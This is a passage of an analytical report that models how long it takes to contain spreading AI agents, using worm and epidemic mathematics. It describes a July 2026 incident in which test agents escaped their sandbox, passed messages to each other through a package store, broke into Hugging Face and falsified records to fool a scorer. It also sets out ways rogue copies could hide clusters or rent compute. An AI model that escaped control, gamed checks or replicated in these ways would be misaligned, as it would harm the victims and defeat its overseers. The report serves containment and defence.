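| Copies share weights | Add a sudden removal with some probability of success | Probably easier | Needs a richer model |
| Behaviour responds to defenders | Let β, γ and the detectable share change during the outbreak | Harder | No stable rate to estimate |

A richer model needs more measurements, and hardly any exist for cooperation. More data would help with every row except the last, which covers how copies respond to defenders. If copies do respond, data from one phase of an incident may not apply to the next, and a longer record may only make a forecaster more confident in rates that no longer hold.

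A defender who can't estimate β could still calculate the fastest growth that the hardware permits. Copies that adapt can hide, wait or choose other targets, but they can't upload a terabyte faster than their connections allow, or run on more machines than have enough memory. If copies must upload large stolen weights themselves, the shortest doubling time is a matter of hours, which may be slow enough to plan around. Hardware puts almost no limit on the growth of an agent made of 50 kilobytes of text.

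## When can the operator simply switch the system off?

Hardware limits matter most when nobody can stop all the copies at once. In kind A incidents, the operator can in principle stop every misbehaving session with one command. In kind B, the agents have many owners, and a model provider can stop only those that use its models. In kind C, the copies are scattered and nobody can switch them all off at once.

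The two main defences against worms are blocking infected machines one at a time and filtering the worm's traffic everywhere. Both have rough counterparts in all three kinds.

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one at a time | End a session | Suspend an account | Shut down a rented server |
| Filtering everywhere | Halt the model, or revoke a credential that every session needs | Screen what the provider's models read | Block known addresses across networks |
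| Clean-up | Delete shared files, rebuild machines | Clear memories and documents | Wipe each machine |
| Who can act | The operator | Model providers and agents' owners | Cloud firms, network operators and device owners |

### One operator, one switch

In kind A, the time to contain an incident is roughly

containment time = detection + decision + execution

The contact rate does not appear in the estimate of shutdown time, because the same command can end ten sessions or a thousand. Faster spread increases the damage done before the operator issues the command but barely changes how long the command takes.

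The best-documented case is from July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

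The timeline below, in UTC, draws on OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Schneier (2026) quotes the summary of the Hugging Face report at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days examining the agents' records at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

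| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package store |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover the intrusion, take the store offline and revoke credentials |
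| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face production machine |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered; it cuts off the agents' access that day |
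| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

After the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to get the alert that led it to act, and then five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. Detection took 98% of that time. But measured from 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights, detection took about a day, and the remaining three weeks passed mainly because staff decided not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company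 missed or did not act on. An estimate that assumed OpenAI would stop the test at the first alert would have been three weeks too short.

In their first attempt at containment, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff removed the credential that all the agents shared and blocked the functions the agents had abused. This was a form of filtering, since one change closed the same route to every session. The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and 47 hours later agents were back on the internet by another route. Filtering has the same weakness against a worm that keeps changing its code.

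### How much did contagion matter?

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 had found the board within a few hours of its first message. Growing from 50 to 1,200 takes between four and five doublings, but a doubling time calculated from these figures would be a poor measure of spread, because many of the later agents came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The group shrank on 12 July, when a large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended together for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI's own schedule therefore probably influenced the size of the group at least as much as any contact or removal rate.

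Contagion affected what the agents chose to do. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that some errors probably remain. Still, the figure suggests that an operator who sees one session misbehaving should assume that others with access to the same channel may soon do the same.

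Ending sessions also leaves in place whatever the agents wrote during them. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Similarly, an old document can restart an outbreak among office assistants. The operator therefore has to clean up shared storage too in order to contain an incident of kind A. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

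The operator also has to know where every copy of the system is running. OpenAI had shut down what it believed was the whole family of research models by 23 July, but found another version, with little traffic, on 29 July. Finding it took ten days from the alert, even though only a small number of OpenAI's staff had been using the research model.

A slow response could also turn kind A into kind C. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that any weights left its systems, but an upload at one gigabit per second would move 2.5 terabytes in that time, more than twice the size of a 500-billion-parameter model. Limiting outgoing traffic to 400 megabits per second would have prevented a full one-terabyte upload in those five and a half hours.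 Preventing it from 8 July until the first stop would have required a limit of about 8 megabits per second. An operator that relies on slow uploads therefore has to base the limit on how long an intrusion might go unnoticed, which is usually much longer than the response to an alert.

### Why do people hesitate?

False alarms are one reason. A hacking test produces much of the activity that security tools look for, so on 27 June, knowing that an alert came from such a test probably made it seem less urgent. Hugging Face missed signals too. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that the company's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody reacted. Security systems often record blocked attacks as routine information, although a persistent attacker will keep trying until an attack works.

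Real incidents are also very rare compared with harmless runs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own past hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms for three real incidents. Staff would need about 700 hours to check them at half an hour each, and would learn to assume that any new alert was false.

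Operators may also hesitate to switch off a system that customers use. The July tests served no customers, so stopping them would have lost only research time, and staff still let them continue. Halting a public model would interrupt everyone who depends on it, possibly including the people responding to the incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which would also help if a provider had to shut down its models.

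The decision to switch off is easier when the operator can stop only part of the system. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all work of one type, all agents of one type or everyone running a particular test. With such a tool, a responder could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and left everything else running.

It was also unclear who should decide whether to switch the system off. In May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It wants its new monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also developing an automatic stop that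 applies if nobody answers.

This is a useful change because uncertainty now leads to a pause by default. If OpenAI meets both targets, the decision should come about an hour after the monitor flags something. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the claim comes from applying the monitors to an incident whose course was already known. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

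The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face, and this may have made things worse. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### When the victim notices first

This was a kind A incident for OpenAI, but Hugging Face could only cut off the agents' access, not stop them. It did not know which model they were running on or who operated them.

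The published timeline covers four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but it begins with preparations on other companies' services. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine on 11 July, so the intrusion itself lasted about two and a half days. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that it noticed on Monday 13 July and cut off access the same day. Long before then, the agents had gone from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several clusters, which took them less than 13 hours.

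On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the attack was traced to OpenAI three days later. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the operator on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests six days earlier, before agents took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

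In the three Anthropic incidents, neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected anything. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review found it. One model published a malicious software package that stayed online for only about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after recognising that the account it had reached was unrelated to its exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open.

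There was also a delay in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Would reporting deadlines shorten the delays?

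The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and California's SB 53, both written in 2025, give developers deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53 is a law on the most capable models.

| Rule | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
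| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and under SB 53 it starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI announced its role one day after linking the agents to the breach at Hugging Face, within the five days that the EU code allows for reporting a serious breach. The preceding twelve days would not have counted toward that deadline. If the 5 July discovery had qualified as a serious breach, the report would have been due on 10 July,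 the day before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It probably would not have qualified, because the damage then appeared to be limited to OpenAI's own package store. Reporting an incident also does not stop a test, although writing the report might have led someone to ask whether the tests should resume.

Both rules may also miss incidents of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so its smaller part in the attack might bring the incident within the rules. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents in the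 July incident falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small tests intended to fool an automated scorer.

The reports go to the EU's AI Office and to California's emergency services agency, and neither rule requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. In the Medicare case, an on-time report to California would not by itself have informed Australia. A deadline for notifying victims would probably help containment more, because victims can revoke stolen credentials and close the accounts that agents are using.

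### Many providers with partial switches

In kind B, a model provider can screen everything its models read for the hostile text, or suspend the accounts of infected agents. Suppose its models run a share s of all agents, and its filter catches a share e of the hostile messages that reach them. If agents contact one another at random, the reproduction number falls from R to

R′ = R(1 − se)

so the outbreak shrinks if se is greater than 1 − 1/R. This is the coverage condition for worm filters, with the provider's market share in place of the share of network paths.

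To stop an outbreak with the R of 1.66 measured among simulated office assistants, se, the share of agents covered multiplied by the share of hostile messages caught, has to exceed 40%. A provider that runs half of all agents would need a filter that catches 80% of hostile messages. If R is 3, se has to exceed 67%, and the same provider could not stop the outbreak alone even with a perfect filter. Three providers that together run 90% of agents could stop it with filters that catch 75%, provided they told each other what to look for.

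Random contact is an optimistic assumption, because colleagues often use the same provider's models and exchange most of their documents with one another. A provider's filter could then clear the outbreak from the offices that use its models without slowing it elsewhere, just as filters at the edge of customer networks did little to protect everyone else. Agents running on open-weight models on their owners' machines have no provider to filter for them.

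Suspending accounts stops infected agents more reliably than a filter does, but it also stops their legitimate work, and owners may move their agents to another provider. Milder measures have drawbacks too. Wu and colleagues cite research in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together.

Blocking a shared channel can do more than filtering one provider's agents, because it affects every agent that uses the channel. In another episode described by Wu and colleagues, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, sharing answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI could stop its own agents from visiting the wiki, but only the people running the wiki could remove the posts for everyone. Large Internet providers had a similar advantage when filtering worms.

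Closing a channel that agents don't need may cause little disruption. When Wu and colleagues switched off networking for one of two test containers, that container could no longer read data from the other but could still run programs locally. An operator can make this change before an incident, when nobody has to decide under pressure.

### Could anyone shut down scattered copies?

In kind C, cloud firms have to close rented servers, network operators have to block traffic, and owners have to clean their own machines. Researchers disagree about how well this would work.

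*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, gave reasons to think that people might be unable to shut down AI copies that had spread beyond the operator's control. Copies that earned money could rent or buy computing power instead of stealing it, and capturing 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy processors through shell companies or use ordinary gaming hardware, which the paper estimated to be about a tenth of the computing power available for running models. They could then spread across many hidden clusters, so that finding one would not expose the rest. The paper concluded that agents that competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their clusters. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, although METR said at the time that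 it was not prioritizing this scenario.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, considers three things governments could do if such a system had already spread around the world: destroy electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI systems to hunt down the rogue one. It finds that none of these is likely to work well, and the first two would do enormous damage. An internet shutdown would also make it harder for defenders to coordinate, as cutting off email did during the Morris worm. But these are last resorts against a system that is already widespread, so the paper gives little reason to doubt that a few dozen copies on known servers could be switched off.

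Sceptics expect the copies' need for computing power, and the network traffic from moving their weights, to expose them long before that point. The owner of a stolen processor also loses valuable computing capacity when it runs at full load. The argument is good when applied to the largest models on stolen hardware, but weaker for small models on household devices, because owners rarely check what those devices are doing.

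The hardest case is a copy that pays for its own cloud computing. The cloud firm sees a customer running a language model, as many customers do, and has no obvious reason to investigate. A fingerprint of the weights would help only if they were stolen and unaltered, and the firm would have to inspect its customers' files to use it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether copies would have to steal computing power or could pay for it.

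The incidents of 2026 support the pessimists' point that organisations often fail to notice intruders. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed theirs. But those intruders were using the organisations' systems, not running large models on them, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether an owner would fail to notice a copy of a model running on a rack of processors.

The speed of removal would probably vary widely. A cloud firm can close a server within minutes once it knows which one to close, while owners of household devices might take years, as they did with Conficker. Responders would also have to coordinate many firms in different countries, none of which would know at first that they had the same problem. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they realised they were dealing with the same problem.

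## How would one calculate a containment time, and how uncertain would it be?

Removing a copy might take minutes on a rented server and years on a household device, so a single typical containment time for AI systems would mean very little. Anyone who wants an estimate has to start from a particular kind of incident and work through these steps:

1. Choose the kind of incident (A, B or C) and the threshold, meaning how many copies or sessions may remain and for how long the count must stay that low.
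2. Estimate growth, as a doubling time d if responders will mostly remove copies, or as a reproduction number R if they will mostly filter.
3. Estimate the reaction time T, counted from the first compromise.
4. Estimate the removal half-life h, and the coverage of any filter or block.
5. Compute the containment time.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.

Step 2 offers two measures of growth because they suit different defences. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and the growth rate r its speed. A defence that blocks a fixed share of transmission has to cut it by a factor greater than R. A defence that finds and removes infected individuals at a steady rate only has to do so at a rate greater than r. Both tests give the same answer given complete information about the outbreak, which is usually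 unavailable.

Their main example is HIV in South Africa, where infections at first doubled about every 18 months. The R implied by that growth depends on how much transmission happens soon after infection. That amount is uncertain, so it is hard to say whether a condom campaign that cuts transmission to a quarter would be enough. The prospects for testing and treating people depend much less on early transmission, because the growth rate and the speed of treatment stay nearly the same whatever one assumes about it.

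If responders remove copies at a steady rate γ, the growth rate falls by γ however much the generation intervals vary, so the outbreak shrinks if the removal half-life is shorter than the doubling time. This is useful for AI copies because nobody has measured how their generation intervals vary. However, if new copies are harder to find than old ones, the growth rate falls by less than the average removal rate.

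### The containment-time formula

Suppose an incident starts with one copy, and the number doubles every d days until responders act at time T. There are then 2^(T/d) copies. From that moment responders remove copies with half-life h, while the remaining copies keep multiplying as before. Each day removal contributes 1/h halvings and copying undoes 1/d of them, so the number halves 1/h − 1/d times a day. Getting back to one copy takes T/d halvings, and therefore

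(T/d)/(1/h − 1/d) = Th/(d − h)

days after T. Adding T gives the whole span:

**containment time = T/(1 − h/d)**

If h is equal to or longer than d, there is no containment time, because copies multiply at least as fast as responders remove them.

A slightly longer version is more useful during an incident. If responders find I copies, can accept M, and have blocked all but a share ε of further copying, the time they still need is

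log₂(I/M)/(1/h − ε/d)

Both versions assume the outbreak has not run short of machines. If only 100 machines can run the model, the number of copies stops growing at 100, and responders should use 100 for I. Both also describe the average course of an outbreak, so the last copy may by chance survive longer than the calculated time.

### Scattered copies (kind C)

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The doubling time is 1.25 days, a rough figure derived from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, and responders start removing copies after ten days. By then, a single initial copy has doubled eight times, to 256 copies.

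With a removal half-life of 12 hours, containment takes about 17 days. Doubling the half-life to 24 hours roughly triples the containment time, to 50 days, and with a half-life of two days containment never happens.

The result is just as sensitive to the doubling time. If d is really one day, there are 1,024 copies on day ten, and a 24-hour removal half-life is no longer enough.

| Doubling time | Copies on day 10 | h = 12 hours | h = 24 hours | h = 2 days |
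|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,024 | 20 days | never | never |
| 1.25 days | 256 | 17 days | 50 days | never |
| 1.5 days | about 100 | 15 days | 30 days | never |
| 3 days | about 10 | 12 days | 15 days | 30 days |

The ratio h/d matters most. When it is 0.4, as with a 12-hour half-life and a doubling time of 1.25 days, a 10% error in h changes the containment time by about 7%. When it is 0.8, a 10% increase in h raises the containment time from 50 days to 83. Containment time is also proportional to the reaction time, so one extra day of delay adds about 1.7 days to the 17-day estimate and five days to the 50-day estimate. The extra day also raises the number of copies at T from 256 to about 450, so the containment time alone understates the damage from a late start.

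Slowing the copying helps most when removal is slow. If responders block half of all further copying from day ten, the 17-day estimate falls only to 15 days, but the 50-day estimate falls to 23, and the case that otherwise never ends takes 90 days. If they block copying completely, the three cases take 14, 18 and 26 days.

These figures apply when every copy is equally easy to remove. Suppose copying stops completely on day ten, but 5% of the 256 copies are on machines where the half-life is 30 days. Those roughly 13 copies would take about another 110 days to fall to one, which would then run for another 43 days on average. If the other 95% had a half-life of 12 hours, responders would remove nearly all of them within four days and could easily think they had finished.

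If copying continues, the same 5% prevents containment altogether. If new copies land on easy and hard machines in the same proportions, R is about 1.6, even though responders remove most copies within a day. To shrink the outbreak, they would have to block at least 37% of further copying.

The calculation assumes exponential growth, but the Toronto worm behind the 1.25-day figure spread at closer to a steady three machines a day. At that rate, about 30 machines would be infected on day ten instead of 256. With a 24-hour removal half-life, the number would fall to five on about day 15, compared with day 38 under exponential growth. But it would never fall below about four if the worm kept infecting three machines a day, which it might do for as long as the machines running its model survived. Both cases are worth calculating until there is enough data to show which applies.

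### Filtering hostile text (kind B)

When hostile text passes between agents with many owners, defenders will probably rely more on filters. If agents contact one another at random and the filter misses nothing, spread stops once the filter covers more than 1 − 1/R of agents. For the most susceptible model in *AgentWorm*, R is 4.2 if one counts the new infections each infected agent causes in one cycle, so the filter would have to cover 76% of agents. If one counts them over the whole infection, with operators cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle, R is 32 and the filter would have to cover 97%.

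The 76% and 97% figures describe the same worm under different clean-up rates, so they are not the two ends of an uncertainty range. The 76% applies if operators clean an infected agent after about one cycle, and the 97% applies if most infections last many cycles. If operators clean half of infected agents per cycle, R is 2.4 and the filter has to cover 58%. An operator therefore needs to know how long agents stay infected before deciding how much the filter should cover.

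Even when the threshold is met, the outbreak may not end soon. Suppose 1,000 of 40,000 agents carry the worm when the filter starts, and the incident counts as contained when that number falls to ten. The continuous rates from *AgentWorm* give the following time to containment.

| Agents covered | If operators clean 5% per cycle | If operators clean 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | never | 15 cycles |
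| 97% | 2,500 cycles | 7 cycles |
| 99% | 130 cycles | 7 cycles |
| 100% | 90 cycles | 7 cycles |

At 97% coverage and 5% clean-up, the outbreak is only just shrinking. If a cycle lasts an hour, 2,500 cycles is about 105 days. Even a perfect filter leaves existing infections in place, so the last row depends entirely on clean-up. With fast clean-up, raising coverage from 97% to 100% barely changes the result. The table counts only infected agents, and old documents or stored messages could still restart the outbreak.

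### Adding up delays (kind A)

If one operator can stop every session, the containment time does not depend on the doubling time and can be estimated by adding up the delays. Suppose detection takes six hours, the decision one hour and the shutdown half an hour. The sessions then stop after seven and a half hours. The containment time is those seven and a half hours plus the time needed to clean shared storage so that new sessions do not pick up the same behaviour.

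The doubling time still determines how many sessions misbehave before the shutdown, up to the number the operator runs at once. If one session misbehaves at first and the number doubles every 30 minutes, all of an operator's 2,000 sessions are misbehaving after about five and a half hours. By the shutdown, the sessions have misbehaved for a total of about 5,500 session-hours.

| Change | Time until sessions stop | Session-hours of misbehaviour |
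|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 hours | 5,500 |
| Detection takes 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 370 |
| Operator runs only 200 sessions | 7.5 hours | 880 |

Halving the detection time shortens the incident by 40% and reduces the misbehaviour by 93%. A cap on the number of sessions limits the damage without relying on detection, but it doesn't shorten the incident.

Estimating the delays is harder than adding them up. If each of the three stages has a 90% chance of meeting its target, and the chances are independent, all three meet it only 73% of the time. Delays also vary widely between incidents. If detection takes six hours in nine incidents out of ten and eleven days in the tenth, the average is about 32 hours, which is not close to either figure. A delay of eleven days is realistic, since OpenAI took about that long in July 2026 to get the alert that finally made it stop its tests. An operator should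 report the ordinary case and the bad one separately, with a probability for each.

### How much does chance matter?

Even with the right inputs, an outbreak can differ considerably from the formula's prediction, mainly because of chance in the first few generations. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, outbreaks had therefore reached 55% of hosts after four hours on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

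Chance has a larger effect on an outbreak with few copies. Zou and colleagues modelled quarantine using equations without randomness because they were studying thousands of computers, and they note that random models suit small systems better. In the kind C example, 256 copies on day ten is an average. If each copy makes new ones at random, at a constant average rate, one outbreak in twenty has 13 copies or fewer by then, and one in twenty has about 770 or more.

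The real range of outcomes may be narrower. The 15 Toronto runs ended with the worm on an average of 20.4 machines, give or take 3.2. The results probably varied so little because every run was short of both graphics processors and easy targets. An outbreak without these limits would be less predictable.

Chance also affects when the last infection ends. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) covers outbreaks in which cleaned machines can be reinfected but removal outpaces new infections. In these outbreaks, the end time follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. Its width is roughly 1/(γ − β). In the kind C example, this is 1.2 days with a removal half-life of 12 hours, but about a week with 24 hours. *Extinction Time Estimate for Subcritical (Binary) Homogeneous Crump-Mode-Jagers Processes* (2026)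 derives the same distribution for copies that are not removed at a constant rate, if the starting population is large.

With d at 1.25 days and T at ten days, constant random rates give these ranges for the day on which the last copy disappears:

| Removal half-life | Formula | Middle 90% of outbreaks, if responders know there are 256 copies on day 10 | Middle 90%, if they know only that it began with one copy |
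|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 17 days | 15 to 20 days | 13 to 20 days |
| 24 hours | 50 days | 31 to 60 days | 19 to 60 days |

With the 24-hour half-life, half of the outbreaks that have 256 copies on day ten are over by day 41, earlier than the formula suggests. By day 50 most have ended, but a few still have several copies, so the average is still one. Close to the threshold, the formula therefore somewhat overestimates how long a typical outbreak lasts and underestimates how long an unlucky one lasts.

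Responders can use the same calculation to decide how long to continue containment measures. *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) applies it to a disease outbreak that grows until an intervention begins, and derives a distribution for how long the intervention must last. In the 24-hour example, responders who stopped on day 50 would leave at least one copy running in nearly one in five outbreaks.

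### Measuring growth while it happens

It is much better to measure the doubling time during the incident than to take it from someone else's experiment. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed a way to do this for Internet worms, using probes to unused addresses. The growth rate is estimated with a Kalman filter, which updates the estimate each time a new, noisy measurement arrives. Background traffic can jump suddenly but doesn't keep growing at a steady rate, so the system reports a worm only when the estimated growth rate has settled around a positive value.

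They tested it on 100 simulated Code Red outbreaks, with about a million monitored addresses. The estimate settled by the time the worm had infected 1% to 2% of vulnerable hosts, and the worm reached 2% after 200 to 258 minutes. That is early in a Code Red outbreak, but 1% of the vulnerable hosts is 3,600 machines, 14 times the number of copies in the kind C example when responders start work.

With fewer copies, the estimate will be rougher. If defenders see every new copy appear, the error in the growth rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of new copies they have seen. After 16 new copies, the error is about 25%, which is the difference between doubling every 1.25 days and doubling every day. To distinguish those two rates with reasonable confidence, defenders would need to see about 64 new copies, which would take until the eighth day if the number doubled every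 1.25 days.

Defenders rarely see every copy, though. In another of the simulations by Zou and colleagues, the monitors covered 131,072 addresses, and an infected host had only a 1.1% chance per minute of hitting one. The average host would run for an hour and a half before anyone counted it. While the worm is growing exponentially, the count would include only about 27% of infected hosts. They derived a correction. If C is the number of hosts seen so far and s is the chance of seeing a given host in one interval, the estimated true number is

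I = (C at the next interval − (1 − s) × C now)/s

This worked well with 131,072 addresses, but the result was very noisy with 16,384. The noise arose because dividing by a small s magnifies every random error in the counts, by a factor of about 130 in the larger system and over 1,000 in the smaller one.

Undercounting the copies makes the remaining containment time look too short, though it doesn't distort the doubling time if the visible share stays constant, since the seen and unseen copies then grow at the same rate. If responders have found only a quarter of the copies, they need two more halvings than they think. That adds less than two days if the removal half-life is 12 hours, but ten days if it is 24 hours. Both figures assume that responders can remove the unseen copies as fast as the others, which is doubtful.

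Monitoring unused addresses has other limits. Rohloff and Başar concluded that passively watching local addresses cannot detect a worm quickly without many false alarms, even with the best possible statistical method and the worm's exact parameters. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005) found in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms* that for worms that do not scan at random, such as Blaster, the monitored addresses have to be spread as widely as possible. An AI copy that chooses its targets might never contact an unused address. Defenders would probably do better to look for signs a copy cannot easily avoid leaving, such as unexplained use of graphics processors, or to scatter decoy machines among the real ones.

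They also have to choose how often to count. Zou and colleagues counted every minute for Code Red and every second for Slammer, and suggested running several estimates in parallel, with different intervals, for a worm of unknown speed. This seems sensible for AI copies too, because the available estimates of their doubling time range from under an hour to 12 days.

### Reporting a range

Forecasts can be very uncertain even when the model fits good data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a simple epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. The model matched the past closely, and the curve was visibly bending. Yet only 26% of the parameter values that fitted the data led to a peak. With the other 74%, the lockdown only slowed the growth. Spain tightened the lockdown the next day, and cases peaked around 18 April.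 Even three weeks after the peak, the predicted date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

Castro and colleagues found the same problem even in artificial data with no errors or gaps, and adding more data did not always narrow the forecast. Forecasts varied most for regions close to the threshold between growth and decline. They concluded that forecasters should give only the probabilities of different outcomes. The containment-time formula has the same weakness when h is close to d, so an estimate for an AI incident should also give only the probabilities of different containment times.

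Suppose responders start on day ten and believe that d is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1.5 days, and h anywhere from 12 to 36 hours. Applying the formula to every combination gives the following:

| Deadline | Chance of containment by then |
|---|---|
| 20 days | 13% |
| 30 days | 33% |
| 50 days | 50% |
| 100 days | 63% |
| Ever | 75% |

The middle values of both ranges, 1.25 days and 24 hours, again give 50 days. Reporting only that number would hide a one-in-four chance that the planned response never works. The average is infinite, so reporting it instead would not help. The true range is wider than the table shows, because the table leaves out random variation, slow machines and any change in the copies' behaviour.

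### Which input to measure first

In this example, the removal half-life, h, is the most valuable thing to measure. If responders learned that d is exactly 1.25 days but nothing more about h, the chance of containment within 100 days would stay at 63% and the chance of never containing the outbreak at 25%. If they learned instead that h is 24 hours, the chance of containment within 100 days would rise to 78% and the chance of never containing the outbreak would fall to almost zero.

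Defenders can also measure the half-life before an incident. They can place harmless test copies on a sample of machines, including badly managed ones and some owned by other organisations that have agreed to take part, and time how long people take to remove the copies. The exercise has to run long enough to include slow removals, which a half-life measured over the first few days would miss.

Defenders can usually measure growth only during an incident, and they should then estimate the growth rate before R. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* explains that epidemiologists typically get the growth rate directly from counts of new infections over time. R is hard to measure that way, so they often infer it from the growth rate and the generation interval. For kind B, where the required coverage depends on R, an operator can prepare before an incident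 by recording how many agents read each message and how long a compromised agent usually goes unnoticed.

If h is already far below d, measuring either more precisely changes little, and the effort is better spent on measuring the reaction time. With a doubling time of three days and a removal half-life of 12 hours, ten of the 12 days pass before anyone starts removing copies. The effort is also better spent on the reaction time for kind A, where an operator can measure it by planting a harmless imitation of a misbehaving session, preferably at a weekend, and timing how long staff take to notice and stop it.
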